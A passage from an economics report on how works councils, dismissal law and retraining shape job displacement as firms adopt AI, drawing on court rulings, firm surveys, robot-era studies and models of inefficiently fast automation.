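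According to *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026), the Commission's executive vice-president, Roxana Mînzatu, still hoped at the end of November that the proposal would be adopted in early December. Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on it, which usually takes years. The labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano want the Act to require risk assessments, human review of automated decisions and collective bargaining over the introduction and design of these systems. They are mainly concerned with workers who keep their jobs. In an October survey they cite, 42% of small and mid-sized EU companies already used AI or algorithmic management.

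*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, an OECD experiment, has been cited in support of bargaining on the grounds that it preserved productivity gains and improved job quality. Workers, managers and council members at three German manufacturing firms negotiated over a simulated system and agreed on a design that they judged would do both. This shows that such a compromise is possible, but nobody measured output or working conditions after a real installation, and the experiment wasn't about displacement.

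### What courts have decided

French judges have stopped employers from introducing AI before consultation ends. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre heard the case of a company that had begun testing several AI tools while still consulting its works council. The company argued that this was only a pilot. The judge decided that it was a first stage of deployment because employees were already using the tools, and suspended the tools until the consultation ended.

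The delay is short, however, because a French council normally has one to three months to give its opinion, after which the employer can proceed regardless. The ruling protects the council's chance to influence the choice of tool but doesn't protect jobs.

Chinese rulings go further in protecting workers from dismissal. Chinese law allows an employer to end a contract, with severance pay, if a major change in objective circumstances makes the contract impossible to perform. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, a company switched to automated map data collection and dismissed a man who had collected the data by hand. The arbitrators held that the dismissal was unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own business decision, not the kind of outside event the law covers.

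A court in Hangzhou reached a similar conclusion in 2026 in the case of an employee who checked the output of AI models for 25,000 yuan a month. After AI took over much of his work, his employer offered him another job at 15,000 yuan and dismissed him when he refused. The court ruled that AI taking over his work was not valid grounds for dismissal and that a job with a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable offer.

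On this point, the Chinese rulings are stricter than German law, which generally accepts automation as a business decision. But these workers won compensation, and there is no sign that they got their old jobs back. The rulings raised their employers' dismissal cost F. Other Chinese courts don't have to follow these rulings, though published cases of this kind influence later decisions.

German courts focus on whether the work has really gone. *Wirksamkeit betriebsbedingter Kündigung bei Wegfall des Beschäftigungsbedarfs* (LArbG Nürnberg, 2026), a ruling by the regional labour court in Nuremberg, restates the general rule that an employer must show in detail that its need for the worker has disappeared completely and permanently, and that reorganising or reassigning tasks isn't enough.

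This could matter a lot for AI, which often takes over part of a job. Suppose the insurer's software does 70% of the work of 50 clerks. The insurer still needs about 15 of them. To dismiss the other 35, it would have to explain how the remaining clerks could do the rest of the work in normal working hours. If they also have to check the software's letters, and this takes longer than the insurer expected, some of the dismissals could fail in court. An employer has a stronger case if it waits to cut jobs until it knows how well the software works.

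### What has happened to jobs at firms that use AI

The largest European study, *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta, Pal and colleagues, 2026), finds higher productivity and no job losses in the short run at firms that adopt AI. It uses data on more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the EU and the United States. Because productive firms are more likely to adopt AI, the study matches European firms with similar American ones and predicts AI use in Europe from the American firms' adoption rates, which a European firm's own performance can't affect.

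AI raised output per worker by an estimated 4%. The gain came from more capital per worker, not fewer workers, and pay was higher at the firms that adopted AI. Medium and large firms benefited most, and investment in software, data and training added to the gains.

This method is better than a plain comparison, but some of the 4% could still be due to demand. If worldwide demand for a type of product is strong, firms that make it may adopt AI and become more productive on both sides of the Atlantic.

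Stable employment also doesn't mean that firms kept their existing workers. An insurer that replaced ten clerks with ten programmers would show no change in employment and probably higher average pay. Aldasoro and colleagues did not test whether works councils or dismissal law made a difference. Their results are equally consistent with institutions having protected European workers and with AI not yet having threatened many of them.

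A European Central Bank survey of about 5,000 firms in the euro area found a similar pattern. In an analysis published in 2026, firms that used AI heavily were about 4% more likely than others to be taking on extra staff. This is weaker evidence of AI's effect on hiring, because growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI.

Santos and Molica (2026), in *Institutional Context and the Employment Effects of Artificial Intelligence in European SMEs*, find that small and medium-sized firms gained more jobs from AI where labour markets were more flexible. This makes sense if dismissal costs discourage firms from hiring, and it fits Canton's finding that firms use less AI where those costs are high. But a firm can add jobs without keeping its existing workers. For example, a firm in a flexible market that dismissed five clerks and hired eight other people would gain three jobs, while a firm under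 strict rules that kept its five clerks and hired one more person would gain only one.

Dismissal is fairly easy in Denmark, the usual model of flexicurity. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out effects larger than about 2% on either. If Danish employers rarely cut hours or pay even though they could have dismissed people cheaply, strict dismissal law probably isn't the main reason for the small effects elsewhere in Europe. But the study runs only to late 2024, and AI systems have since become far more capable.

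### What German tax advisers planned

In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) tested what employers plan to do when they learn that AI could do more of their staff's work than they had thought. They invited everyone on Germany's official register of tax advisers to take a survey between November 2024 and April 2025, and analysed answers from 1,736 active firms.

The advisers first estimated how much of the work in four occupations a computer could already do. The researchers then showed a randomly chosen group their own guesses next to estimates from the research institute of Germany's employment agency. The institute put the share of core tasks that could be automated at 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. Nearly all the advisers had guessed too low for clerks. Those who saw all four figures raised their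 estimates by an average of 13 percentage points for clerks and about 9 for advisers and auditors.

Because chance decided who saw the figures, differences in later answers show the effect of the information.

| Outcome | Without the information | Effect of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Staff the firm expects to dismiss (% of workforce) | 23.1 | No clear change |
| Staff it expects to hire (% of workforce) | 13.6 | No clear change |
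| Expected revenue growth (%) | 12.2 | +1.6 points |
| Expected profit growth (%) | 10.4 | +2.6 points |
| Expected wage growth (%) | 6.3 | +0.3 points |
| Plans further training (% of firms) | 76 | About +5 points |
| Plans to adopt AI (% of firms) | 71 | +9.4 points |

*German tax advisory firms. The effects assume an average change in beliefs about all four occupations. Source: Brüll and colleagues.*

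The firms expected to use more AI, train more people and earn more, but to pass little of the gain on to staff. For a clerk on €45,000, the extra wage growth would be about €135. This is partly because the government sets the price of many tax services, so a firm can't easily charge more for faster work, but it can serve more clients with the same clerks.

Few of the institutions described in this report applied to these firms. The median firm had nine employees, which is too small for most of German dismissal law to apply, and very few workplaces of that size have a works council. More than half of the firms could probably have dismissed a clerk fairly cheaply, but learning that software could do all of a clerk's core tasks didn't make them plan to. The effects of learning this were about the same in firms above and below the median size. Since the median is close to the size at which dismissal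 law starts to apply, the law probably isn't why the larger firms didn't plan cuts, although this comparison is imprecise.

Scarce labour is a better explanation. In 2023 there were more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk. An employer who let a clerk go would have struggled to find another, which is a reason to retrain even when dismissal is cheap. The advisers themselves also said that clients want to deal with a person, and some clients still hand over a year's receipts on paper.

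Among firms that already used AI regularly, learning more about automation reduced both planned dismissals and planned hires. French employers have similarly had fewer departures and fewer openings for newcomers in occupations exposed to AI.

But firms may not carry out these plans, and some of the plans look odd. Firms expected to dismiss almost a quarter of their staff over three years, in a market where dismissals are rare and replacements are hard to find. Some respondents may have counted people they expected to leave for other reasons.

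Brüll and colleagues therefore also checked whether firms posted vacancies between April and August 2025. They found no effect and say that their estimate excludes even moderate ones. That is true in percentage points, but only 1.3% of firms posted a vacancy, so relative to that rate the margin of error runs from a fall of about 15% to a rise of almost 40%. The vacancy data also seem to miss most hiring. A nine-person firm that hires 13.6% of its workforce over three years would hire someone in roughly one four-month period out of seven, about ten times the rate at which these firms posted vacancies.

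Firms planned more specialised training courses, but the survey doesn't show whether these would prepare a clerk for a different job or just teach her to use new software.

### Call centres with strong and weak representation

Call centres are useful for comparing office work under different institutions because they use similar technology everywhere and managers can measure nearly everything an agent does. Virginia Doellgast's *Disintegrating Democracy at Work* (2012) compares American and German telephone companies. Where German works councils were strong, managers tended to train agents for a wider range of tasks, give them more control over their work and limit individual monitoring. American managers relied more on narrow jobs, close monitoring and discipline, even in some unionised centres.

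Broad training should help when a chatbot takes over the simple calls. An agent who already handles billing, technical faults and sales can move to the harder calls more easily than one who has read from a single script for years. She needs less training and is more likely to succeed at it, so retraining her should cost the firm less. But this is an inference from how the centres organised work before today's AI. Doellgast didn't measure whether the German agents kept their jobs after automation.

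Her later work with Ines Wagner and Sean O'Brady looked at newer software in Germany and Norway, where worker representatives used their legal rights and data protection law to limit how employers could use data on individual call centre agents. Institutions therefore seem to have changed how employers use software to manage these workers, but the evidence on displacement is still limited.

The German advantage was limited because telephone companies could move calls to subcontractors with weaker councils and lower pay, and many did. An employer that can outsource work has less reason to bargain over software with its own council, and a strong council may even lead it to outsource sooner.

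The outcome for workers is clearer at Australia's Commonwealth Bank. In July 2025 the bank said it would cut 45 call centre jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime to handle them. It took the case to the national labour tribunal. In August the bank admitted that it hadn't properly considered whether the jobs were still needed, and let the workers choose whether to keep their jobs, move to other ones or leave.

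The union was able to stop the cuts without a veto because it had a right to consultation, members who knew how busy the phones were, and somewhere to take the dispute. Stopping the cuts also cost the firm little, because the bot wasn't yet doing the work. A union would find it much harder to defend 45 jobs if the calls really had disappeared.

### What American employers do without these institutions

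Most American employers can dismiss staff without consulting anyone, yet early surveys found that they retrained workers more often than they laid them off. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed firms in its region in August 2025. About 40% of service firms used AI, up from 25% a year earlier. Only 1% reported laying anyone off because of it in the previous six months, while roughly a third had retrained staff. However, 13% expected layoffs over the next six months.

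These figures count firms, so a bank that dismissed 5,000 people would be counted the same as a restaurant group that dismissed two. "Retrained" can also mean a short course on using a chatbot. The layoff figures leave out employers that shrink their workforce by not replacing people who leave. About one service firm in eight said it had hired fewer people because of AI, which made reduced hiring far more common than dismissal.

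A later survey of American executives by Baslandze and colleagues (2026) also found little sign that total employment would fall in the near term. But larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforce, while smaller ones expected modest growth. Executives expected routine clerical work to shrink relative to skilled technical work. The larger companies' expectations matter more for displaced clerks, because much clerical work is done there.

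These surveys do not rule out that institutions make a difference. If AI had displaced few people by 2025, firms under either system had little reason to dismiss anyone, and dismissal law would have had almost nothing to prevent. The comparison will be more informative once large American employers make the cuts they expect.

According to Stan, the research firm Forrester reports that 55% of employers regret laying off workers for AI, and it expects them to quietly reverse half of those layoffs. Most of the restored jobs would be abroad or pay much less, so the dismissed workers wouldn't necessarily benefit. The first figure is self-reported and the second is a forecast, so neither shows how many people have been rehired.

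German law would make this harder but wouldn't always prevent it. The Nuremberg court also confirmed that an employer can't dismiss workers and have outsiders do the same tasks under its own direction. If the insurer dismissed its clerks because of AI and immediately brought in cheaper agency staff to do their work, the dismissals would be invalid. But it could lawfully hand the whole task to an independent contractor. The court would judge the dismissals by what the insurer could reasonably expect when it gave notice. If the insurer honestly believed that the software would do the work, and hired cheaper staff a year later because the software couldn't, the clerks would probably have no claim to their old jobs.

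## Which findings about robots hold for cognitive automation?

The robot findings are a reasonable guide to AI where a firm has other work for displaced people that will last several years, but a poor guide where AI soon takes over that work too. The finding most likely to hold for AI is that firms keep incumbent workers and hire fewer beginners, which already seems to be happening in occupations exposed to AI.

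Robots also arrived in factories that could often sell more as their costs fell. In *Robots and Employment*, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022) found that cheaper robots led Japanese industries to employ more people for this reason. Firms that adopt AI may not be able to expand sales in this way, and other robot findings also depend on conditions that may not hold for AI.

| Finding about robots | Condition it depends on | Does AI meet it? | Prediction for AI |
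|---|---|---|---|
| Young entrants lost more factory jobs than incumbents | Firms shrink by hiring less | Yes, so far | Fairly firm |
| Cheaper robots raised employment in Japan | Customers buy much more as costs fall | In some industries | Reverses where demand is limited |
| German workers stayed by changing occupation within their plant | The firm has other work | More often in large firms | Untested |
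| Experience made incumbents costly to replace | They know things that outsiders don't | Less, if AI helps newcomers catch up | May weaken or reverse |
| Works councils raised retention and perhaps training | Adoption is a visible event that both sides can negotiate | Not when staff adopt the tools themselves | Probably weaker for such tools |
| Retained workers often stayed for many years | The new job lasts | Unknown | Reverses if the job is short-lived |
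| Councils raised retention only where hiring was easy | The firm still needs people | Only while the jobs exist | Untested |

Research on robots offers almost no findings that could apply to professional work. *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe*, a 2022 study, links robots to fewer job separations, but finds no significant effect in occupations that involve mostly non-routine mental work. Robots couldn't do that work, so the result doesn't suggest that those workers are safe from AI.

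### Will customers buy more?

Adachi and colleagues used robot prices from 1978 to 2017. Welding robots, which carmakers use heavily, became steadily cheaper, while the assembly robots that electronics firms use fell in price much less. Robot prices therefore fell by different amounts in different industries, for reasons that had more to do with robot engineering than with the industries' own sales.

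Adachi and colleagues found that when robots became 1% cheaper for an industry, it used 1.54% more of them, produced 0.62% more and employed 0.44% more people. The employment result was similar when they instead used export prices or the prices other industries paid, which an industry's own boom would affect less. They had only 13 industries, one of which combined everything outside manufacturing, but the direction of the results looks reliable.

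Their model, slightly simplified, explains when automation adds jobs:

employment growth ≈ (ε − σ) × c − a

Here c is the percentage fall in the product's cost, and a is the percentage of labour that automation makes unnecessary. The term ε measures how strongly sales respond to price, and σ measures how readily production shifts towards tasks that have become cheaper.

Suppose AI removes a fifth of the labour behind an insurance policy and cuts the policy's cost by 8%. If σ is 0.5, the industry will employ more people only if ε is above 3, meaning that a 1% price cut raises sales by more than 3%. The Japanese estimates imply an ε of roughly 2.4, but the price effect behind it disappears when the sample includes electrical machinery, one of the largest robot buyers. For insurance, ε is probably far lower, since few drivers would buy a second policy if prices fell. One insurer could still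 grow, but mainly by taking customers from rivals.

Even robots didn't always increase employment. In Japan, one more robot per thousand workers raised local employment by about 1.9%, while the comparable American estimate is a 1.7% fall. Average hours in the Japanese areas fell by about 2% and hourly pay rose by 4%. Adachi and colleagues suggest that long-term employment, seniority pay and company-level unions made Japanese workers less likely to object to robots, which may explain why Japan adopted them so early. They don't test whether these practices also explain the job growth.

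*The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of managers at 440 German companies, all with works councils and at least 50 employees. Among those that had become more productive through AI, 82% put some of the time saved into better products and fewer errors, 70% cut overtime and 40% cut staff. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack stress that only a minority cut staff, but 40% is a lot when every company has a works council. The survey doesn't show whether the companies that cut staff dismissed people or just didn't replace those who left.

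### Is there other work in the firm?

Dauth and colleagues found that most of the extra German workers who stayed at their plants during the robot era had moved to a different occupation there. A large insurer may also be able to move workers to disputed claims, fraud or sales, and AI may create other openings. The tax advisers in the experiment by Brüll and colleagues expected new tasks in legal technology, compliance monitoring and working with AI.

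In Danish research that Henseke (2026) cites in *From Exposure to Adoption*, only about 8% of chatbot users said AI had given them entirely new tasks, rising to 17% where employers actively promoted its use. Henseke's own study of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries found no detectable effect of generative AI on whether workers lost or gained tasks. Most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024, when only 12% of workers used generative AI, so the result describes a very early stage of adoption.

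A nine-person tax office has few other jobs to offer a displaced worker, and it usually has no works council to ask for one on the worker's behalf. These limits of small firms mattered less for robots, because the plants that bought them tended to be larger than others, as Findeisen and colleagues note. A small office can subscribe to a chatbot without investing in machinery. A start-up can build its claims department around AI without ever hiring clerks, which leaves no clerks for a works council or dismissal law to protect.

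Office work can also move abroad more easily than work in a car body shop. If the insurer could fill the disputed-claims job in another country for €10,000 a year less than the retrained clerk would cost, the €6,400 advantage of retraining her in the earlier example would disappear in about eight months. Dismissal law makes the insurer pay to dismiss her, but doesn't require it to place the new job in her country.

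### What if newcomers learn faster?

An experienced clerk is worth keeping partly because a newcomer needs months to catch up, and AI may shorten that time. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) reviews a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of 5,172 customer support agents. With AI assistance, the agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved most, while the most skilled became only slightly faster and sometimes did slightly worse work.

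This lowers the hiring cost H, which makes dismissal more attractive. But the same assistance could help the displaced clerk learn her new job. With a dismissal cost of €10,000, the insurer in the original comparison would have spent €27,000 on retraining to save an expected €17,500. Suppose AI halves both the cost of retraining and the part of H that comes from training newcomers and waiting for them to become productive. That part is about four-fifths of H on the Swiss figures, so H falls from €15,000 to about €9,000. Retraining now costs €13,500 and saves about €13,400, so retraining and dismissal cost the insurer almost the same.

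Faster learning can therefore help incumbents, because it lowers the cost of both routes but not the cost of dismissal. It stops helping them if newcomers soon do the work equally well for lower pay.

### From a robot purchase to a software update

A factory that installs its first robot has to choose the machine, finance it and rebuild part of the line, so a works council has a plan and a date to negotiate over. Having a date also let Findeisen and colleagues measure retention and training before and after it.

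Much office AI has no date on which the employer introduced it. Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 10,000 German employees in the second half of 2024 for *Low Barriers, High Stakes*. Of these employees, 64% used AI tools and 20% used them frequently, but only about a third of users said their employer had introduced their main tool. A works council that negotiated over every AI purchase by the employer would have missed most of these tools.

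Employees whose main AI tool came from their employer used AI more intensively and took part in more training, but they also faced more AI-based supervision. *Digital Transformation and the Changing World of Work (DiWaBe 2.0)* (Schlenker, Arntz and colleagues, 2025), which describes the same survey, reports no difference in continuing training between AI users as a whole and non-users. Employers may therefore temporarily increase training when they introduce AI, as they seem to have done with robots, but not when employees adopt it themselves. These are only correlations, and employers that already train a lot may also be more likely to provide AI tools.

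Employers influence AI adoption even when they don't buy the tools. Using surveys from Europe and the United States, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that AI use was closely linked to how firms managed their staff and whether they encouraged its use. Henseke found that workers in exposed occupations were especially likely to use AI if they had a say in decisions at work. A works council could therefore use training and workplace rules to influence how AI spreads, even when there is no purchase to negotiate over.

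Software can take on new tasks even after a firm has officially bought it, whereas robots keep doing much the same tasks for years. Adachi and colleagues assume in their main estimates that a robot lasts 12 years. The insurer's management and council might settle the terms for using software to draft letters, only for an update a year later to extend it to disputed claims. A council could ask for an agreement that reopens talks whenever the software takes on new tasks.

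Agreements on AI are becoming more common, though most companies still have none. The number of companies reporting an agreement rose from 4 in the 2024 survey by Krzywdzinski and Wotschack to 31 in the 2025 survey. Where management didn't regularly involve the works council, the two sides typically clashed over pilot projects, including how long they should run, whether to bring in outside experts and how to handle performance data.

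### How long must the new job last?

In the original comparison, the insurer had a vacancy to fill. Suppose instead that it could dismiss the clerk and hire nobody. It could still retrain her for useful work, such as checking the software's letters, but AI may take over that work too. Let s be the yearly value of her new work minus her pay, and n the number of years that work lasts.

Dismissing her now costs F. Retraining her costs T + L and, if it succeeds, earns n × s. The firm then pays F anyway, either straight away because the training failed or n years later because the job has gone. Ignoring discounting and the chance that she leaves voluntarily, F cancels out, and retraining pays only if

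T + L < p·n·s

With T + L at €27,000, p at 0.7 and s at €10,000, the job has to last more than about 3.9 years. As long as the firm would still rather pay the dismissal cost than keep the worker without work, raising that cost from €10,000 to €100,000 doesn't change this minimum, because retraining only postpones the payment.

F has some effect again when workers may quit. If the clerk has a 30% chance of leaving before the job ends, a firm that retrains her may never have to dismiss her. With F at €30,000, the job then needs to last only about three years, ignoring the work the firm loses when she leaves.

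A job guarantee changes the result much more. If the firm must pay her €45,000 salary whether or not she has work, the salary is no longer an extra cost of the new job, so the firm gains everything she produces in it, which is €55,000 a year in this example. The job then has to last only about eight months to justify the training, provided the guarantee lasts at least as long. For short-lived jobs, a promise not to dismiss people therefore gives the firm a much stronger reason to retrain them than a high dismissal cost does.

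Nobody knows how long most jobs alongside AI will last. Many of the German manufacturing workers in the robot study were still at the same plant 20 years later, so their employers had plenty of time to recover the cost of training. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, a 2026 study of job postings, finds that exposure to AI changes over time and varies within occupations. If an employer chooses a retraining course because an occupation looks safe today, that occupation could stop being safe before the employer recovers the cost of the course.

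### What American public retraining can show

Public retraining in the United States has rarely moved people into work that is harder to automate. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, studied about 23 million periods of participation in programmes under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main source of public money for retraining. They scored the change in each participant's position from −1 to 1, basing half the score on pay and half on whether the new job involved less routine mental and manual work.

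About 45% of participants returned to the same industry and 27% to the same occupation. Only about 5% received formal training, while most got lighter help such as job matching and career advice. Of those with formal training, 61% had a positive score, compared with 58% of those without. Most of the improvement was in pay, and some low earners would probably have recovered without the programme.

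Training linked to an employer did better, with registered apprenticeships and customised training each producing positive scores in 71% of cases. This supports training people for a specific job, as the insurer would do with its clerk. But the apprentices' new jobs were, on average, no less routine than their old ones, so there is no sign that the training made them less exposed to automation.

These figures are weak evidence about training by employers. Jacobs and Canedy could calculate the full score for less than 1% of untrained participants and about 8% of trained ones, and the score leaves out people who didn't find work. They don't claim that training caused the differences, because participants choose whether to train. Employers also choose their apprentices. About 84% of participants were unemployed when they joined, whereas the insurer's clerk still has a job and knows the firm.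 The participants most like her had a job but had received notice, and 49% of them had a positive score, compared with 57% of the unemployed.

The study also measures exposure to older kinds of automation, so moving from routine bookkeeping to less routine analysis would count as an improvement even if AI could do the analysis too. The results are a reason to doubt that existing public programmes could easily replace retraining inside firms, but they don't show how well firms would retrain workers.

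### Would works councils matter more if replacements were plentiful?

In the robot study, works councils raised retention only where hiring was easy. If AI puts many clerks out of work, hiring should become easier, so councils seem likely to matter more, as long as the insurer still has jobs to fill.

But AI could eliminate jobs and so make workers plentiful. The insurer would then dismiss clerks without replacing them, and the council would have no other job to propose, though it could still delay the dismissals and negotiate compensation. The robot study doesn't cover this case well, because the plants that adopted robots were still hiring. Councils may therefore matter more for retention at first and less later, if firms go from replacing dismissed workers with new hires to needing fewer workers.

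### What if AI can do the new job too?

In the extreme case, AI can do every job the insurer might train the clerk for, at lower cost. No training is then worth paying for, and an insurer that keeps the clerk is in effect paying income support.

Firms might keep some skilled workers because AI systems sometimes fail. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that can let workers practise on tasks that AI already does better. The practice lowers output today but preserves skills for when the AI fails. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm needs those skills less often and gives workers less practice. This reason for retention would therefore weaken over time, although a firm that can't tolerate rare failures might keep a few experts for longer.

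Dismissing each of the other clerks would cost €30,000, only eight months' salary, so the insurer would let them go unless they were about to leave anyway or had a job guarantee. Under a guarantee, keeping 50 clerks without work would cost €2.25 million a year in salaries, an expense the West Coast dock employers never had to bear in the 1960s.

Support from employers would also miss people who have no employer. Marciniak cites research by Hui, Reshef and Zhou in which freelancers in exposed occupations lost work and income after the release of ChatGPT and image generators. Employees would get the support only if their firm could afford it. A rival insurer that had started with AI instead of clerks would have no displaced staff to pay, so it could charge lower premiums and take the customers whose premiums funded the guarantee.

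## Would these institutions change the pace and direction of AI deployment?

Dismissal law and works councils probably slow AI deployment somewhat, though nobody has measured by how much. They may also lead firms to reject systems that displace many people for a small gain. They have very little influence over what AI developers build.

Arguments about pace often conflate three claims: that these institutions slow adoption, that slower adoption has drawbacks, and that some slowing is worth those drawbacks. Even if all three are true, works councils or strict dismissal law could still be a poor way to slow AI adoption.

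### How much of Europe's lag do institutions explain?

In early 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs, compared with 32% across six European countries, according to Bick and colleagues. The details of this gap are only partly consistent with European labour law being the cause.

More Americans have the education, jobs and employers that go with high AI use in every country. This accounts for 6.1 points of the average 10.9-point gap in AI use, leaving 4.8. With the American mix of workers and firms, Sweden would use AI about as much as the United States does, despite its strong unions and seniority rules for dismissal. Britain would fall further behind with that mix, even though its dismissal law is fairly light and it has no German-style works councils.

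Among workers whose employer gave them neither AI tools nor training, 47% used AI if the employer encouraged it and 10% if it didn't. Differences in encouragement alone statistically account for 80% of the gap in AI use between the United States and Europe, though this share overlaps with the effect of the mix of workers and firms. European employers may encourage AI less because of labour law, since a manager who can't easily reassign or dismiss people has less to gain from urging them to use it. Sadun (2026), in *Discussion of Mind the Gap*, leaves open whether weak encouragement is a sensible response to institutions or a result of poor information and resistance to change.

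The best evidence against blaming labour law for Europe's lower use of generative AI at work is that Europeans also use it less outside work. Demirer (2026), in *Discussion of “Mind the Gap”*, points out that in the same surveys, 61% of Americans used it for personal purposes, compared with 43% to 55% in the European countries. Works councils don't restrict personal use, so a gap of this size suggests that much of the gap at work has other causes, even though some people pick up the habit at work. Demirer notes that Europe also adopted barcode scanners and streaming later. Other regulation may matter too: in his own research, European firms' use of information technology fell 20% relative to American firms' after the EU's data protection law took effect.

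Bick and colleagues don't test dismissal law or works councils directly. If these institutions affected only the part of the gap not explained by the mix of workers and firms, they would account for at most 4.8 points, and the figures on personal use suggest much less. They could account for more, because labour law can also affect a country's mix of industries and firm sizes. Canton and Cette and colleagues found less AI use under strict dismissal rules, which is consistent with the rules slowing adoption somewhat, but their correlations can't show how much of the difference the rules caused.

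### What does a delay cost?

So far, the cost of Europe's lag looks modest. Bick and colleagues report that, by workers' own estimates, AI saved 2.3% of all working hours in the United States and 1.4% in Europe. For a clerk earning €45,000 a year, the difference is worth about €400 a year.

Industry figures suggest a larger loss. American industries where AI use was 10 points higher had 3.7 points more productivity growth between 2019 and 2025, relative to their earlier trend. At that rate, Europe's lag would lower output per hour by about 4%. This estimate is probably too high, because productivity growth may already have been speeding up in industries that adopted AI early, and Bick and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the difference. Labour institutions would account for only part of either estimate. But the same delay will reduce output more as AI becomes more capable.

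Customers also lose from a delay. Suppose software costing €750,000 a year could do the work of the German insurer's 50 claims clerks, who together earn €2.25 million a year. If competition forces the insurer to pass on the saving, its 100,000 customers each pay €15 less a year. A works council that delays the software by a year costs those customers €1.5 million in total.

The delay helps the clerks little if they face the same job search a year later. It pays for itself only if they use the year to prepare and the average clerk spends at least eight months less out of work as a result (€1.5 million divided by €2.25 million a year, assuming the new jobs pay the same). Early notice and training might achieve that for some clerks, but a dispute over the wording of an agreement wouldn't.

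The delay also protects fewer jobs if customers can switch to a start-up or a foreign insurer that already uses the software. This risk is greatest in work that is easy to buy from abroad, such as translation or programming.

### Why firms might automate too fast

Economists have modelled three reasons why firms might automate faster than is good for everyone.

First, displaced workers can't borrow against their future earnings. A firm weighs its savings over many years, but a dismissed clerk with nothing in the bank needs money now. In the model in *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024), displaced workers have to wait for a chance to change occupation, may spend time unemployed or retraining, and lose 18% of their productivity when they move. Automation therefore cuts their income when they need it most, and firms don't take this into account.

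Beraja and Zorzi calculate that a government that cannot fully compensate displaced workers should temporarily tax investment in automation. In their simulation of the American economy from 1980, the best tax starts at about 5%, rises to between 6% and 7% over a decade and falls to about zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.8% of their consumption, other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.2%.

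That gain is small, and it could be smaller or larger for AI. Consumption in the model rises by only 5.3% over the first 40 years, so slowing a more productive technology would mean forgoing more consumption. But Beraja and Zorzi find larger gains from slowing when displaced workers' wages fall behind faster. They also assume that unemployment benefits replace 40% of earnings. Where benefits are more generous, workers need to borrow less and the case for slowing is weaker. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, also favour temporary taxes on new technology, even if everyone gains from it in the long run.

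The second reason is that workers are also customers. A firm that lays people off keeps the whole saving, while the loss of their spending falls mostly on other firms. In the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, each of N competing firms automates a share of its tasks equal to

(s − ℓ/N) / k

If the firms could act together, they would earn the most by automating only

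(s − ℓ) / k

Here s is what a firm saves on each automated task, ℓ is the spending the industry loses when a worker is laid off, and k measures how quickly further tasks become harder to automate. In one of the paper's examples, AI costs 30% of a wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's product, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay, so s is 0.7 of a wage and ℓ is 0.35. With seven firms and k equal to 1, each firm automates 65% of its tasks. All seven would earn more if each automated 35%, but no firm would gain by cutting back alone.

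The example depends heavily on workers spending half their income in one industry. If they spent 5%, which is more realistic for insurance, the firms would automate 69.5%, when 66.5% would be best for them jointly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a model with one industry understates the problem, because laid-off workers also spend less everywhere else. That is true, but owners may spend or invest what the firms save, and a central bank can cut interest rates when spending falls. The basic model also holds output constant, so when spending drops, customers get the same goods at a lower price. The calculation counts the firms' lost revenue but not this gain to customers.

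The third reason is that retraining capacity is limited. When many workers are displaced at once, they wait longer for instructors and course places, and some give up. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) compares a transition that takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of full adoption with one that takes 4.4 years, assuming that AI eventually automates 35% of work in both cases. In the slower transition, 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force, compared with 26% in the faster one.

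Levy Yeyati estimates that the faster transition is better only if full adoption of AI raises labour productivity by at least a further 7.2%, or 12% if people's time outside work is given no value. The three forecasts he uses for comparison are 1.4%, 4.1% and 9.4%, so the slower transition is better under two of them, and under all three if the threshold is 12%. The result depends on retraining capacity, which nobody has measured. He assumes that the system can handle 2.6% of the workforce a year, and with twice that capacity the required gain drops from 7.2% to 3.4%.

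### Are councils and dismissal law the right brake?

None of these models includes a works council or treats dismissal law in detail. Beraja and Zorzi recommend a temporary tax, while Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated task. Levy Yeyati doesn't recommend a specific policy, but his results support expanding retraining or spreading displacement over more years. These remedies reach a different set of people than labour institutions do.

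| Remedy | Slows start-ups with no staff to displace? | Applies if a firm just stops hiring? | Gives displaced workers money? | Ends after the transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary automation tax | Yes | Yes | Only if the government passes it on | Yes |
| Required severance pay | No | No | Yes | Only if the law says so |
| Slow or uncertain dismissal procedures | No | No | Partly, as pay during the delay | No |
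| Works council consultation | No | Sometimes | Through a compensation plan | No |

Severance pay is the closest to the optimal policy in the models. Beraja and Zorzi name it as an alternative to their tax, along with higher payroll taxes for firms that lay people off because of automation. Severance pay makes displacement more expensive and gives workers cash when they can't borrow. Legal uncertainty also costs the firm money, but much of that money goes to lawyers rather than workers.

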